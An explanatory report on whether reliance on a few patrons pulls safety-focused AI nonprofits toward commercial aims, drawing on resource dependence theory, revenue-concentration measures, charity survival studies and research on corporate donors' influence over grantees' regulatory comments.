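# How dependence on a few funders can pull safety-focused AI nonprofits toward commercial goals

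## What mission drift is and how funding might cause it

Several organisations that build or study advanced AI began with a promise to put safety or public benefit ahead of profit, and relied on a handful of donors or investors for money. Suppose one such lab, funded by a few wealthy people, is selling products and answering to investors ten years later. It may have drifted from its mission because it depended on so few funders. But it might have done the same with a thousand small donors if the work cost more than donations could cover.

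### Nonprofits, companies and patrons

A nonprofit may make a profit, but it must put any surplus back into its purpose rather than distribute it to owners or the people who control it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann used this rule to explain why nonprofits exist. Buyers who cannot judge quality, such as students choosing a college, may trust a seller that has no owners to enrich. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) disputes that account because university rankings now give students a good deal of information, while dental practices mostly run for profit even though their patients can judge very little. It argues that purpose itself explains more of the success of nonprofits. On either account, the rule removes owners' gain as a motive for neglecting the mission. A nonprofit can still sell services, pay high salaries or own a company, and it still needs funding.

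A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter also requires directors to weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Any informed and disinterested decision satisfies this duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, not the members of the public whom the company was meant to benefit. Those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Legal enforcement of the mission therefore depends on investors, who may gain the most from its neglect.

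In this report, a patron is a donor or investor whose money the organisation could not quickly replace. Even a donor who gives 40% of the budget is not a patron if five others are ready to replace that money. A safety commitment is a public or legal promise by an AI organisation to limit, test, delay or stop work for safety reasons.

### Drift and adaptation

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organisation's activities or priorities away from its stated purpose. A lab can drift even if its charter doesn't change.

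*Change Can Be Good*, a draft paper by the political scientist Joannie Tremblay-Boire, distinguishes two kinds of mission drift. In programmatic drift, a nonprofit takes on programmes that do not fit its mission because they bring in money it needs to survive. In administrative drift, fundraising and paperwork crowd out the programmes. Tremblay-Boire expects nonprofits with few institutional funders to be at greater risk of programmatic drift, since each funder can press for its own projects. For example, a foundation might urge a food bank to start a career counselling service, which is a decent idea but takes staff and money away from providing food. She expects additional funders to weaken that pressure but raise the risk of administrative drift, because each one requires its own reports. Some small charities may choose a single funder to limit this paperwork.

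Practitioners disagree about where the danger lies. Clements (2026), in *Mission Drift*, a guide for Australian nonprofits, says the risk is higher for organisations that have several funders with different priorities. If that is right, adding funders could pull a nonprofit's mission in several directions, and relying on a single sympathetic funder might be safer.

Tremblay-Boire uses "mission adaptation", as distinct from drift, for changes that help an organisation pursue its purpose in new conditions, and gives the example of a nonprofit hospice that learned from a large for-profit competitor and gained a clearer sense of its own mission. Research on business-like practices in nonprofits has moved in a similar direction. Meyer's *Breaking Good?* (2025), a review of three decades of this research, describes how early warnings of mission drift gave way to a more nuanced view.

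Mission drift in AI labs is hard to distinguish from adaptation because the same act can be either. If a lab promised to publish all its research and now withholds some, it has adapted if it does so because the results could help someone build a weapon, but drifted if it does so to protect a product. One rough test is whether the lab would have made the change if money were not a concern. But a lab can argue that it needs revenue to stay at the frontier, and needs to be at the frontier to make AI safe, and by that argument almost any commercial step counts as adaptation. Safety commitments are useful evidence because they are specific enough for an outsider to compare what a lab promised with what it later did, and to check what reason it gave for the difference.

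### Resource dependence theory

The standard account of how funders gain influence comes from two organisation theorists, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*. Their resource dependence theory holds that whoever controls a resource an organisation needs, and cannot get elsewhere, gains power over its decisions. They took the core of it from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who had argued in 1962 that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person. Write $P_{FL}$ for the power of a funder F over a lab L, and $D_{LF}$ for the lab's dependence on the funder. Then

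$$P_{FL} = D_{LF}$$

The lab depends more on the funder when it wants what the funder controls more, and less when it can easily get the same thing from others. The funder can also depend on the lab, so the funder's advantage is the lab's dependence minus the funder's, $D_{LF} - D_{FL}$. Nonprofit Quarterly (2006) lists political legitimacy, public recognition and reliable contractors among the things funders need, and a lab has some bargaining power if a donor values its good name.

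Jaquette's university lecture slides, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, reduce Pfeffer and Salancik's account to three sources of dependence. A hypothetical lab that gets $40 million of its $50 million budget from one donor illustrates all three.

1. Importance. This has two parts: the share of the organisation's inputs that the resource makes up (here 80%), and whether the organisation could keep going without it. The two can come apart, since a resource that costs little may still be one whose loss stops all work.
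2. Discretion. The provider must be free to decide who gets the resource. Every organisation needs electricity, but a power company cannot simply refuse to sell it, so it has little hold over its customers. A donor who has signed a binding five-year pledge is in a similar position, at least until year five. A donor who decides afresh each December is not.
3. Alternatives. If three other foundations would step in within months, the donor's threat to leave carries little weight.

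A funder has strong influence only when all three conditions are present. Measures of funding concentration, such as the Herfindahl index (the sum of each source's squared share of total revenue), reflect only the size of the shares, so two labs with identical accounts can depend on their donors to very different degrees.

A funder with power over a lab can influence its decisions in several ways, most plainly by attaching conditions to a grant. As Nonprofit Quarterly describes it, the nonprofit then has to satisfy its funder even though it exists to serve others. According to *Resource Dependence Theory*, a review by Nienhüser (2008), giving in can make matters worse because a funder who has succeeded once expects to succeed again. Funders can also influence the choice of leaders, since those with power tend to favour executives who will preserve it.

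Funding can also change an organisation's goals more slowly, by shifting influence among its staff. Pfeffer and Salancik held that staff who bring in an organisation's critical resources gain influence over its decisions. Jaquette gives the example of the University of Nebraska Omaha, where the local business community provided the most resources and the business school, which had the closest ties to it, came to influence decisions more than other faculties did. By the same reasoning, if a lab began to depend on product revenue, its product teams would gain influence relative to its safety teams, even if no investor ordered the change.

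The theory predicts that an organisation will move towards whatever its payers want, so a patron who cares about safety should pull a lab towards safety. Concentrated funding should push a lab towards commercial goals only if the patron has commercial aims from the start, or if payers with such aims replace a safety-minded patron. The theory also suggests how that replacement might happen. One of the main ways to escape dependence is to find other sources of money, which for a nonprofit often include sales. A lab that commercialises may therefore be trying to regain its independence from donors, and may end up depending on customers and investors instead.

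Nienhüser judged resource dependence theory well confirmed. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, reviewed every article in 29 leading journals that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's 1978 book up to 2011. The great majority cited it only as a formality, but researchers who had derived specific hypotheses from it had largely found support. Those hypotheses mostly concern mergers, alliances, boards and executive succession in firms, so they don't directly test whether a charity stays loyal to its mission. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, add that the book's own analyses of mergers and shared directors compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for the organisations within them. Nienhüser also notes that Pfeffer and Salancik listed many ways to respond to pressure but never worked out when an organisation will comply and when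 it will resist.

Sherer, Suddaby and Rozsa de Coquet (2019), in *Does Resource Diversity Confer Organizational Autonomy in Arts Organizations?*, found that performing arts nonprofits with several types of revenue (government money, private gifts, corporate gifts and earnings) had more freedom to pursue their own goals than those that relied on one type. They did not compare nonprofits by number of funders, and a theatre with all four types of revenue may still have one dominant donor.

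Tremblay-Boire asked 52 randomly chosen Canadian charities about their funders. Fifteen said that at least one funder had tried to impose a new activity or alter an existing one. Only three of the fifteen said they had complied, while others refused or negotiated. Charities may not like to admit giving in, as she acknowledges, and a third of the sample had revenues under $50,000, so the results are weak evidence about a lab with hundreds of employees. She also reports no comparison between charities with few funders and charities with many, so her proposition about concentration remains untested. Still, if the answers are roughly honest, funders commonly pressure charities to change their activities, but charities comply much less often.

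### The chain from few funders to weaker commitments

Cornforth (2014), in *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, argued on theoretical grounds that heavy dependence on one resource provider can lead to mission drift. For an AI organisation the argument needs five links:

1. A few funders supply most of the money.
2. The organisation cannot replace them quickly.
3. They withdraw, set conditions, or cannot cover rising costs.
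4. Sales or investors fill the gap.
5. The new payers gain power, and safety commitments weaken.

Any of these links can fail. An organisation that loses a grant can shrink instead of becoming commercial, and investors can accept terms that leave the founders in charge. Among labs that already have few funders, if each of the remaining four links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, only about 41% of the labs would complete the chain. The 80% figure is invented, but it shows that a series of individually likely steps may not describe what happens in most cases.

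The third link covers two different cases. In one, a funder uses its power over the lab by threatening to leave unless the lab changes course, and a wider base of donors would help. In the other, a funder gives willingly but runs out of money, which involves no use of power. If the lab's costs have outgrown all available gifts, more donors might not help. High costs would then push the lab toward investors, and dependence on a few donors would affect only how suddenly the funding gap opened.

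Drift may have causes other than dependence on a few funders. One is the cost of computing. Training advanced models may take so much hardware that any lab at the frontier has to seek investors, however many donors it began with. If so, labs with a broad base of donors should commercialise about as often as labs with a narrow one. Labs may also loosen their commitments because a rival is about to release something, in which case the timing should follow the rival's moves more closely than the lab's own funding. Tremblay-Boire likewise expects more of both kinds of drift where nonprofits compete harder for money. Or the founders may have wanted a large company all along, or come to want one, and chosen their funders to suit, so that the ambition led to the funding. A young lab whose founders pick its backers, staff and legal form seems a likely exception to Pfeffer and Salancik's general view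 that circumstances explain far more of what organisations do than individual leaders do. These causes can also work together, as when a race between labs raises the cost of computing beyond what donors can pay.

### Three kinds of organisation

Only AI labs founded as nonprofits can go through the whole chain, from gifts to investment. The best-known case is OpenAI, which began in 2015 with a few donors and later raised money from investors.

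Anthropic and DeepMind, both companies with a safety mission, had investors or a corporate parent to answer to early on. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Neither had a charity to convert, so their records are mainly evidence about the last step in mission drift, which is whether powerful backers weaken safety commitments and whether legal safeguards can stop them.

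Most nonprofits that research or evaluate AI safety, such as METR, which measures AI models' capabilities, do not build frontier models and have far smaller computing bills than developers that do. Many of them rely on a few foundations. Such a group is probably more likely to drift by letting its funders' interests shape its research agenda, or by becoming reluctant to criticise the labs whose models it needs to test, than by launching a product. Its accounts would not show its dependence on the labs, because it depends on them for access to models rather than for money.

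## How concentration is measured and what it does to a nonprofit's finances

Researchers who study nonprofit finances usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which economists devised for trade and industry. If a nonprofit has $n$ sources of revenue and source $i$ supplies a share $s_i$ of the total, the index is

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2$$

The concentration index is the sum of each source's squared share of the budget. It is 1 when one source supplies everything and $1/n$ when $n$ sources supply equal amounts. Squaring gives large shares extra weight. One donor who provides half the budget adds 0.25 to the index, while five donors who provide 10% each add a total of 0.05. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal sources that would produce the same score.

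### Counting types and counting payers

The score depends on what counts as a source. Most studies count types of revenue, such as donations, fees and investment income, whereas the argument about powerful funders concerns payers. Suppose charity A gets 80% of its money from one donor and 5% from each of four others, while charity B has twenty donors who give 5% each. Both live entirely on donations, so by type both score 1.0. By payer their scores are

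$$H_A = 0.8^2 + 4 \times 0.05^2 = 0.65 \qquad H_B = 20 \times 0.05^2 = 0.05$$

Charity A has the equivalent of about one and a half equal donors, and charity B has twenty.

Measuring concentration by type of funder can even rank charities in the wrong order. If charity C gets half its money from one foundation and half from one government agency, it scores 0.5 by type and looks more diversified than charity B. But charity C would lose half its budget if either funder left, while charity B would lose only 5% if one of its funders did.

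Researchers count types of revenue largely because they can see that data. US charities must publish most of Form 990, their annual tax return, which divides revenue into types. An attachment, Schedule B, names donors who give $5,000 or more in a year, but it stays confidential for public charities. Duquette, Kanter and Karol (2026), in *“B” is for “Big Gifts”*, used these records to make the first comprehensive map of which major donors give to which US charities. One of the three worked at the US Treasury, and few outsiders could repeat the work.

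Schedule B filings for 2023 recorded $474 billion in major gifts. Only about 2% of these gifts from individuals, foundations and companies were $1 million or more, but they supplied at least 70% of the money from each kind of donor. According to Duquette and colleagues, most charities now get a large share of their donations from a small share of their donors. They map who gives to whom, but do not compare how charities with few donors and those with many fare. Schedule B can also overstate the number of independent donors, since one person who gives through both a foundation and a company could appear under two names.

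The number of revenue types a researcher counts also affects the concentration score. *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research* (Chikoto, Ling and Neely, 2016) compares two organisations, one with revenue streams of $1, $49 and $50 and the other with $25, $25 and $50. If a researcher merges the first two streams in each, both organisations score 0.50. If the researcher keeps them separate, the first scores 0.49 and the second 0.375.

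They then calculated the index in four ways for the same 103,701 US nonprofits, dividing revenue into three, four, seven or thirteen types. With each version, they tested whether nonprofits with more diverse revenue had grown more slowly between 1998 and 2003 and whether their revenue was less steady. They rescaled the index so that 0 means a single type of revenue and 1 means an even spread across all types. A negative number in the table below therefore means that more diverse nonprofits grew less or had steadier revenue. "Donation-funded" nonprofits have at least two types of donation income and little variety in their other income, and "fee-funded" nonprofits have the same pattern with fee income. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

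| Types counted | Growth, all nonprofits | Growth, donation-funded | Volatility, donation-funded | Volatility, fee-funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.004 | −0.066* | 0.063* | 0.061* |
| 4 | −0.006 | −0.096* | −0.023 | 0.217* |
| 7 | −0.077* | −0.149* | −0.006 | 0.146* |
| 13 | −0.074* | −0.159* | −0.050 | 0.179* |

A researcher who sorted revenue into three types would conclude that concentration is unrelated to growth. With thirteen types, the same nonprofits appear to grow about 7 percentage points less over five years if their revenue is evenly spread than if it all comes from one type. Neither version helps much in predicting a particular nonprofit's growth, because the full statistical model, including its other variables, explained only about 3% of the variation. Even the version with thirteen types doesn't distinguish between funders of the same type. If the donors to charities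 A and B gave directly, all their money would fall under "direct public support", and the two charities would still have identical scores.

### Does diversification steady revenue?

The usual argument for diversification comes from modern portfolio theory, which finance researchers developed to explain why investors should hold a mix of assets. If one source falls while another holds up, the total moves less than either. The Herfindahl index fits this argument only under certain assumptions. Suppose every source is equally volatile relative to its size, with volatility $\sigma$, and every pair of sources has the same correlation $\rho$. Then the volatility of total revenue is

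$$\sigma_{total} = \sigma\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)H}$$

If donors make their decisions independently, $\rho$ is 0. Charity A's revenue is then 81% as volatile as a single donor's giving, and charity B's only 22%. If the correlation is 0.5, the figures rise to 91% and 72%, and charity B loses much of its advantage. If all donors cut back together, $\rho$ is 1 and the number of donors makes no difference. The index also treats all sources as equally volatile, although a membership fee may be far steadier than income from shares.

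Carroll and Stater (2009), in *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations*, found that nonprofits could make their revenue less volatile by diversifying, particularly by relying equally on earned income, investments and contributions. William Foster of Bridgespan, a consultancy for nonprofits, drew a more modest lesson from their work. He told Ruvinsky, in *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*, that the first 5% or 10% of diversification matters most, so a nonprofit needs only a small second source. That pattern may partly come from how the concentration index is calculated. A nonprofit that moves the first 10% of its revenue to a second source lowers its score from 1 to 0.82, but going from a 60/40 split to an even one lowers it only from 0.52 to 0.50.

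Later work has made the benefit look less certain. Chikoto and colleagues used a similar measure of volatility and found no significant relationship between it and diversification in their full sample, however many types of revenue they counted. In the 2025 dissertation *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility*, Choi notes that Carroll and Stater's model included the previous year's volatility alongside controls for each nonprofit's fixed characteristics, a combination that can bias the estimates.

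The effect of diversification also depends on which revenue replaces which. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* (2014) compares two changes that increase diversification equally, as measured by the Herfindahl index. A nonprofit that replaces some earned income with donations can expect steadier but lower revenue. One that replaces some investment income with donations can expect revenue that is both steadier and higher.

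Concentrated revenue may be riskier for nonprofits funded by donations than for those that charge fees. Researchers who estimated risk directly from portfolio theory found that, across their whole sample, nonprofits with more concentrated types of revenue had less risky finances. But more than half of the sample relied mainly on commercial income. Among nonprofits that relied on donations, greater concentration went with greater risk. Chikoto and colleagues found that fee-funded nonprofits with more varied income were consistently more volatile, but they found no dependable pattern among donation-funded ones. Averages based mainly on organisations with paying customers therefore offer little reassurance to a safety nonprofit that relies on donations.

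Recessions are a harder test of diversification, because many sources of money can shrink at once. Choi followed 10,661 US nonprofits from 2004 to 2012 and divided their revenue into government grants, private donations, fees and investment income. In normal years, nonprofits with a more even mix had slightly steadier revenue. Average volatility before the recession was about 0.99%, and a nonprofit with revenue spread evenly across the four types had volatility 0.156 percentage points lower than one with a single type. Choi calculated these percentages on the logarithm of revenue, so for a charity with $30 million a year, the benefit is roughly 3% of revenue, against typical swings of about 17%.

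Choi concludes that this protection disappeared in the recession, and that diversification made revenue less stable in the recession's worst two years. The evidence for the second claim is weak. In the main analysis, which dated the recession from 2007 to 2009, the effect of diversification did not change by a statistically significant amount. When Choi narrowed the recession to 2008 and 2009, the change was significant, at 0.108 percentage points. But that figure appears to be an adjustment to the normal-year benefit of 0.156, which would leave a benefit of 0.048 rather than a harm. Choi also included only nonprofits with accounts for at least seven of the nine years, so those that closed during the recession are missing.

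The pattern differed by field. Choi found no significant benefit from diversification for education, health and human services nonprofits, which had fairly stable revenue anyway. Nonprofits in the arts and in public and social benefit work (which includes advocacy and science groups) depended more on discretionary giving. They benefited from diversification before the recession but not during it, and afterwards those with more diverse sources had less stable revenue. Government grants and fees were steadier sources, while investment income increased volatility, especially during the recession.

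An AI lab could have the same difficulty. If its donors hold technology shares, its investors specialise in technology and its customers are technology companies, a slump in that industry could reduce all three types of revenue at once.

### Closure and survival

Volatile revenue is an inconvenience for a charity with large reserves and may be fatal for one without them. Tuckman and Chang (1991), who introduced the Herfindahl index to nonprofit research, wanted to know which charities could absorb a financial shock without cutting services. *Non‐profit vulnerability* mentions the loss of a major donor as an example of such a shock. Tuckman and Chang proposed four warning signs:

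- low net assets, which leave little to fall back on;
- concentrated revenue;
- low administrative costs, which leave little to cut before programmes suffer;
- a low or negative margin between income and spending.

One study ranked 4,700 nonprofits on four measures and treated the worst fifth on each as vulnerable. It classed 42% as vulnerable on at least one measure and 1% on all four. The standard is relative, so a fifth of nonprofits would fail each test even if all of them were rich. Other researchers compared these measures with two models of corporate bankruptcy and found that neither the measures nor the models predicted financial distress well, alone or in combination. An index of revenue types is an especially poor warning of the loss of a major donor. Charities A and B have the same score on this index, but A would lose 80% of its income if its largest donor left.

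Studies of revenue concentration and financial health have produced conflicting results. In an online survey of 170 nongovernmental organisations in sub-Saharan Africa, those with four or more types of revenue were 87% less likely to be financially vulnerable than those with one. But among 501 nonprofits in New Jersey, those with more diverse revenue reported more financial stress in the years around the 2008 recession. These nonprofits may have diversified because they were already in financial trouble.

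Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, suggest that any average effect of concentration is slight. Hung and Hager (2019) pooled 296 effects from 40 studies and found that nonprofits with more diverse types of revenue were in slightly better financial health, a statistically significant difference. Lu, Lin and Wang (2019) combined 23 studies and found that concentration made almost no difference to vulnerability, and that concentrated nonprofits had somewhat greater financial capacity, meaning the resources to operate and grow.

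Writing in Nonprofit Quarterly, Hung and Hager call the findings "messy and conflicting". Part of the reason is that studies measure "financial health" differently, using revenue growth, assets, operating margin or survival. A charity can do well on one measure and badly on another. For instance, one that grows quickly on a single grant looks healthy by revenue growth until the year the grant ends.

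A study of 153 UK charities offers a better explanation for some of the disagreement. The researchers suspected that the type of income mattered more than its concentration. Using accounts from 2010 to 2015, they compared 50 charities that had closed with 103 still operating, and divided income into grants from governments and foundations, donations, and money from the charities' own activities. Charities that survived got less than 25% of their income from grants on average, while those that closed got about 60%. In any year, more than half of the closed charities relied on grants for over 70% of their income, and at least half of the survivors got less than 10% from them.

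The researchers then built several statistical models. In the simplest, which included concentration but not the types of income, more concentrated charities were less likely to survive, as several earlier studies had found. Concentration no longer had a significant effect once the researchers added the shares of income from grants and donations. Charities that got a higher share of their income from grants were less likely to survive, while those that got a higher share from donations were more likely to. Concentration had apparently looked harmful in the simplest model because many concentrated charities relied on grants. The results held when the researchers used figures from 2011, 2013 or a three-year average instead of the last year before closure.

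Grants tend to arrive in large blocks for fixed periods, with no guarantee of renewal. A charity that gets the same grant year after year may never learn to raise money in other ways, and may have nothing to replace the grant when it ends. The study gives the example of Kids Company, a UK charity that closed after it lost the government grants that were its main source of income. In one of the models, charities with more variable grant income were more likely to survive, perhaps because they had learned to cope with interruptions. That result disappeared when the researchers added the types of income to the model.

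Reserves may also be part of the explanation. About 85% of the large charities that closed, and 60% of the small ones, had assets worth six months' income or less, compared with 45% of the survivors. Reserves give a charity time to look for another funder, which matters for the second link in the chain, whether an organisation can replace its funders quickly.

The sample may include too many grant-dependent failures. The researchers found the closed charities through news reports, because the regulator removes the accounts of charities that cease to operate, and a charity that collapses after losing a big public grant is more likely to make the news than one that quietly winds down. They also deliberately included more large closures than a random sample would have. With only 50 closures, few results stayed significant when they analysed large and small charities separately. They assumed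 that closures had financial causes but could not confirm it. The UK government favoured greater use of grants during the period studied, and conditions elsewhere may differ. Myser (2016) found no significant effect of dependence on grants in US data.

The UK study didn't count funders either. Its grant category includes both charities with one large grant and charities with thirty small ones, and its donation category would include a charity funded almost entirely by one billionaire. The finding that donations are safer than grants is therefore weak evidence about a lab with one very rich donor. It may apply better to a safety nonprofit that depends on two or three fixed-term foundation grants, since the danger seems to come partly from how such funding starts and stops.

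### Why nonprofits concentrate their revenue

Most successful nonprofits get most of their revenue from one type of source, which suggests that concentration by type is not very dangerous. In Bridgespan's *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding*, Kelley, Senbet and colleagues (2025) examined a random sample of 175 organisations in civil rights, the environment and youth services. They sorted revenue into five categories (government, earned revenue, foundations, individual donations and corporate grants) and found that 74% of the nonprofits got at least half their revenue from one category. Another 11% had no dominant category, and the remaining 15% had published too little to tell. The main category supplied about three-quarters of revenue on average, and nonprofits relied on it to the same degree whatever their size. Bridgespan had earlier found even greater concentration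 among US nonprofits with over $50 million a year in revenue, which got about 90% of it from their main category on average.

The advantage of this approach is specialisation. A team that is good at writing grant applications may have no talent for selling services or running a membership drive. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Beyond Sustainability* points out that each line of business needs its own support system, which adds to the cost of administration and fundraising. Hung and Hager add that a new source may cost more than it brings in at first, and that it can put off existing supporters. A museum visitor who buys a book in the gift shop may feel they have contributed enough, in which case the museum makes $15 on the book but misses a $150 donation.

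Specialisation also helps a nonprofit find payers who already want what it does, which Kelley and colleagues call a "natural match". Civil rights groups in their sample relied mainly on foundations, which often fund advocacy that governments and companies rarely support, while youth services relied mainly on government. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Truth or Consequences*, an analysis of nonprofits' accounts, found that a nonprofit's main source of revenue predicted its profitability better than its number of sources did. Some diversity helped, but too much could raise costs and complicate operations.

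Some evidence also suggests that nonprofits with concentrated revenue grow faster. Chikoto and Neely (2014) used US tax returns from 1998 to 2003 in *Building Nonprofit Financial Capacity* and found that concentrating revenue in fewer types of source was associated with growth in total revenue. Nonprofits that grew also spent more on administration and fundraising, though not on high executive salaries, so the savings from specialisation have limits. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* reported that diversification harmed finances among 11,335 emergency nonprofits between 2003 and 2020.

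These results don't prove that concentration causes growth, because a charity that is very good at raising one kind of money will tend to become larger and more concentrated. *Organizational Capacity, Resource Environment, and Revenue Diversification Among Chinese Nonprofit Organizations* found that nonprofits with a well-established professional workforce, and those in places with plentiful resources, were more likely to concentrate their revenue. Strength may therefore lead to concentration as well as result from it. Studies of growth over several years also have to leave out nonprofits that closed, so if concentration makes a nonprofit more likely either to thrive or to collapse, these studies will mostly find the ones that thrived.

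Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether concentration is the best strategy, only that it is the most common. By concentration, they mean reliance on one category of funder, and they write that a nonprofit that relies on foundations will often work hard to attract many of them "rather than relying on just a handful of stalwarts". Their advice is compatible with having many funders, and a lab that gets 80% of its budget from one donor could not use it to defend that dependence.

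If an AI nonprofit that wants to depend less on its patron finds more donors, its concentration by payer falls, but its score on the usual index of revenue types stays the same. Only a new type of revenue, such as sales, counts as diversification by that index. Choi notes an existing argument that diversification can dilute a nonprofit's focus on its mission, particularly in human services. The standard advice not to rely on one source could therefore encourage the drift an AI nonprofit hoped to avoid, if its leaders take "source" to mean a type of revenue.

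### From finances to mission

The financial studies bear on the first three links in the chain from few funders to weaker commitments. They show how common it is to rely on one type of revenue, that some organisations cannot replace lost income in time, and that the end of a grant can close a charity. They mostly concern types of revenue rather than individual funders, so they are indirect evidence about a lab with one or two funders. They are also better at detecting a funder's departure than its demands. If a charity keeps its grant by agreeing to change its programme, it stays open with steady revenue, and its accounts may look normal.

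The same problem is more serious for the fifth link, the weakening of safety commitments. If a lab abandons its safety testing to release a profitable product and its revenue then grows steadily for ten years, it is a success by every financial measure in these studies. A lab that refuses an investor's terms and shrinks to a tenth of its size looks like a failure, even if it kept every promise it made.

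A few researchers have studied outcomes other than finances. Kim (2014) asked whether diversification could explain attendance at cultural nonprofits, after finding no earlier tests of whether such financial ratios reflect a nonprofit's ability to deliver its programmes. The result depended on the definition of diversification, and the simple split between donations and earned income was a more reliable guide to attendance. Attendance is closer to an arts organisation's purpose than its finances are, but a theatre that replaces difficult new plays with popular musicals may attract larger audiences while drifting from its mission.

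*The Effect of Revenue Diversification on Output Creation in Nonprofit Organizations* (Berrett and Holliday, 2018) found that nonprofits with more concentrated revenue offered a narrower range of goods and services. These nonprofits may have kept to their original purpose, or a dominant payer may have chosen which services survived. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what each nonprofit had set out to do, who paid it, and what it stopped doing after its funding changed. Hung and Hager reviewed decades of financial research and regard it as an open question whether a nonprofit is better off with many funders than with one.

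## How a dominant funder changes what a nonprofit does

A funder can change a nonprofit's work without giving it an order. Funders can restrict grants to certain projects, set reporting requirements, or take a seat on the board. Staff who hope for another grant may also avoid upsetting a funder, even if it has asked for nothing.

A funder can also change a whole field just by choosing whom to support. Suppose ten nonprofits of equal size work on the same policy, and five favour strict rules while five oppose them. A funder who dislikes strict rules gives the five opponents enough money to triple their output. Opponents now publish three-quarters of the field's reports, although no nonprofit has changed its views or drifted from its mission. This effect, which researchers call selection, makes a funder's influence hard to measure, because a nonprofit chosen for its views looks much like one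 that adopted those views to get the money.

### How funders exert influence

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) describes a leaked 1994 budget in which the Mobil Foundation, an oil company's charitable arm, explained how most of its grants would benefit the company. In some cases, the foundation seems to have simply chosen grantees whose work already suited Mobil. It recommended $15,000 for a biological research station in Bermuda, where one scientist's findings were "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities". At another grantee, the National Safety Council, Mobil had a representative on the board and took credit for a 1989 board resolution against requiring alternative fuels until studies had shown them to be safer.

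Coca-Cola was more closely involved with the Global Energy Balance Network, an anti-obesity group to which it gave $1.5 million. Emails show that the company's chief health and science officer suggested content for the group's website, advised on who should lead it, and edited the mission statement, in which the group blamed obesity mainly on a lack of exercise. The group closed after the company's role became public.

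Restrictions and reporting rules can change a charity's work even when the funder means well. In *Negotiating for survival*, Henderson and Lambert (2017) studied four mid-sized Scottish charities and interviewed people at ten grant funders. Funders often limited grants to between three and five years and preferred new projects, so charities struggled to pay for established services. Funders also wanted project budgets and counts of people served. Three of the charities built their accounts around these demands and then used the same accounts to make their own decisions. At one charity, a bank wanted its grant to reach 1,000 children from special schools, but the chief executive thought the children would have had a better experience if the charity had served only 600.

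A funder's influence may be hardest to detect when a nonprofit withholds criticism in the hope of another grant, because unpublished criticism leaves little evidence. Bertrand and colleagues report that Peabody Coal, a frequent donor to the St Louis branch of the NAACP, the US civil rights organisation, stopped giving after the branch criticised fossil fuels to the federal environmental regulator. When the branch president asked about the missing grant, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends". Any other grantee that heard the story would know what to avoid without being told.

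Concentrated funding should make this caution stronger. If a nonprofit thinks speaking out carries a 10% risk of losing a grant, its expected loss is 0.5% of its budget when the grant supplies 5% of that budget, and 8% when it supplies 80%. The practical difference is larger, since a nonprofit can survive losing 5% of its budget but may not survive losing 80%.

### Corporate donations and comments on regulation

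US federal agencies must publish most proposed rules for public comment and consider the comments before making the rules final. Comments from nonprofits can carry extra weight because regulators expect nonprofits to be independent of business. Bertrand and colleagues tested whether corporate donations compromise that independence.

They matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with the tax records of corporate foundations. Their sample included 892 large US companies and 11,002 nonprofits, all of which had commented on at least one rule. Each nonprofit had also received a grant from at least one of the foundations.

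For every combination of company, nonprofit and year, the researchers checked whether both organizations had commented on the same rule. They had in 0.175% of cases. The likelihood was 0.133 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 76%, if the company had donated to the nonprofit that year or the year before. That is about one extra case of shared commenting for every 750 pairs with a recent donation, so the great majority of donations had no visible effect on who commented. But big companies support many nonprofits, and about a tenth of the average company's comments concerned a rule on which a recent grantee also commented.

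The researchers then compared what the comments said. They turned each one into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its vocabulary and gives more weight to rare words. For two vectors $a$ and $b$, their measure of similarity was the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two comments have the same mix of content, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. After a recent donation, the company's and grantee's comments were slightly more similar, by 4.7% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the scores typically vary).

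Corporate donors may still benefit from their grants. When a company's recent grantee had commented on the same rule as the company, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment by 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that usually name commenters also cited the company about a third more often. These results hardly changed when the researchers accounted for how much the company spent lobbying the agency.

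### Separating influence from shared interests

A drug company and a health charity will often comment on the same rules, and the company is more likely to fund that charity than one unrelated to health. Donations and comments could therefore be linked even if the money had no influence. To account for this, Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of company and nonprofit with itself over time. After a donation, the two commented on the same rules 76% more often than they usually did. When the researchers also allowed for years in which either organization was unusually active, the increase fell to 46% but remained statistically significant.

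They also looked at donations in the year after a comment. If a lasting shared interest explained the pattern, these later donations should predict shared commenting about as well as earlier ones. With the strictest controls, the later donations did not predict it. This result also makes it unlikely that companies were mostly rewarding nonprofits for past comments.

The evidence on wording is weaker. Similarity rose by 6.1% of a standard deviation when the researchers compared each pair with itself, and by 3.2% when they compared pairs from the same industry and type of nonprofit that were writing to the same agency. Both results met only a lenient standard of significance, under which a result this large could appear up to one time in ten even if there were no real effect.

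Similar words can also express opposite views, so Bertrand and colleagues scored how negative each comment was. Donations had no consistent relationship with how closely a grantee's score matched its donor's. They conclude that grantees were not attacking their donors' positions in similar language. But if companies were buying opinions, one might expect donations to bring grantees' attitudes closer to their donors', and the scores show no sign of that.

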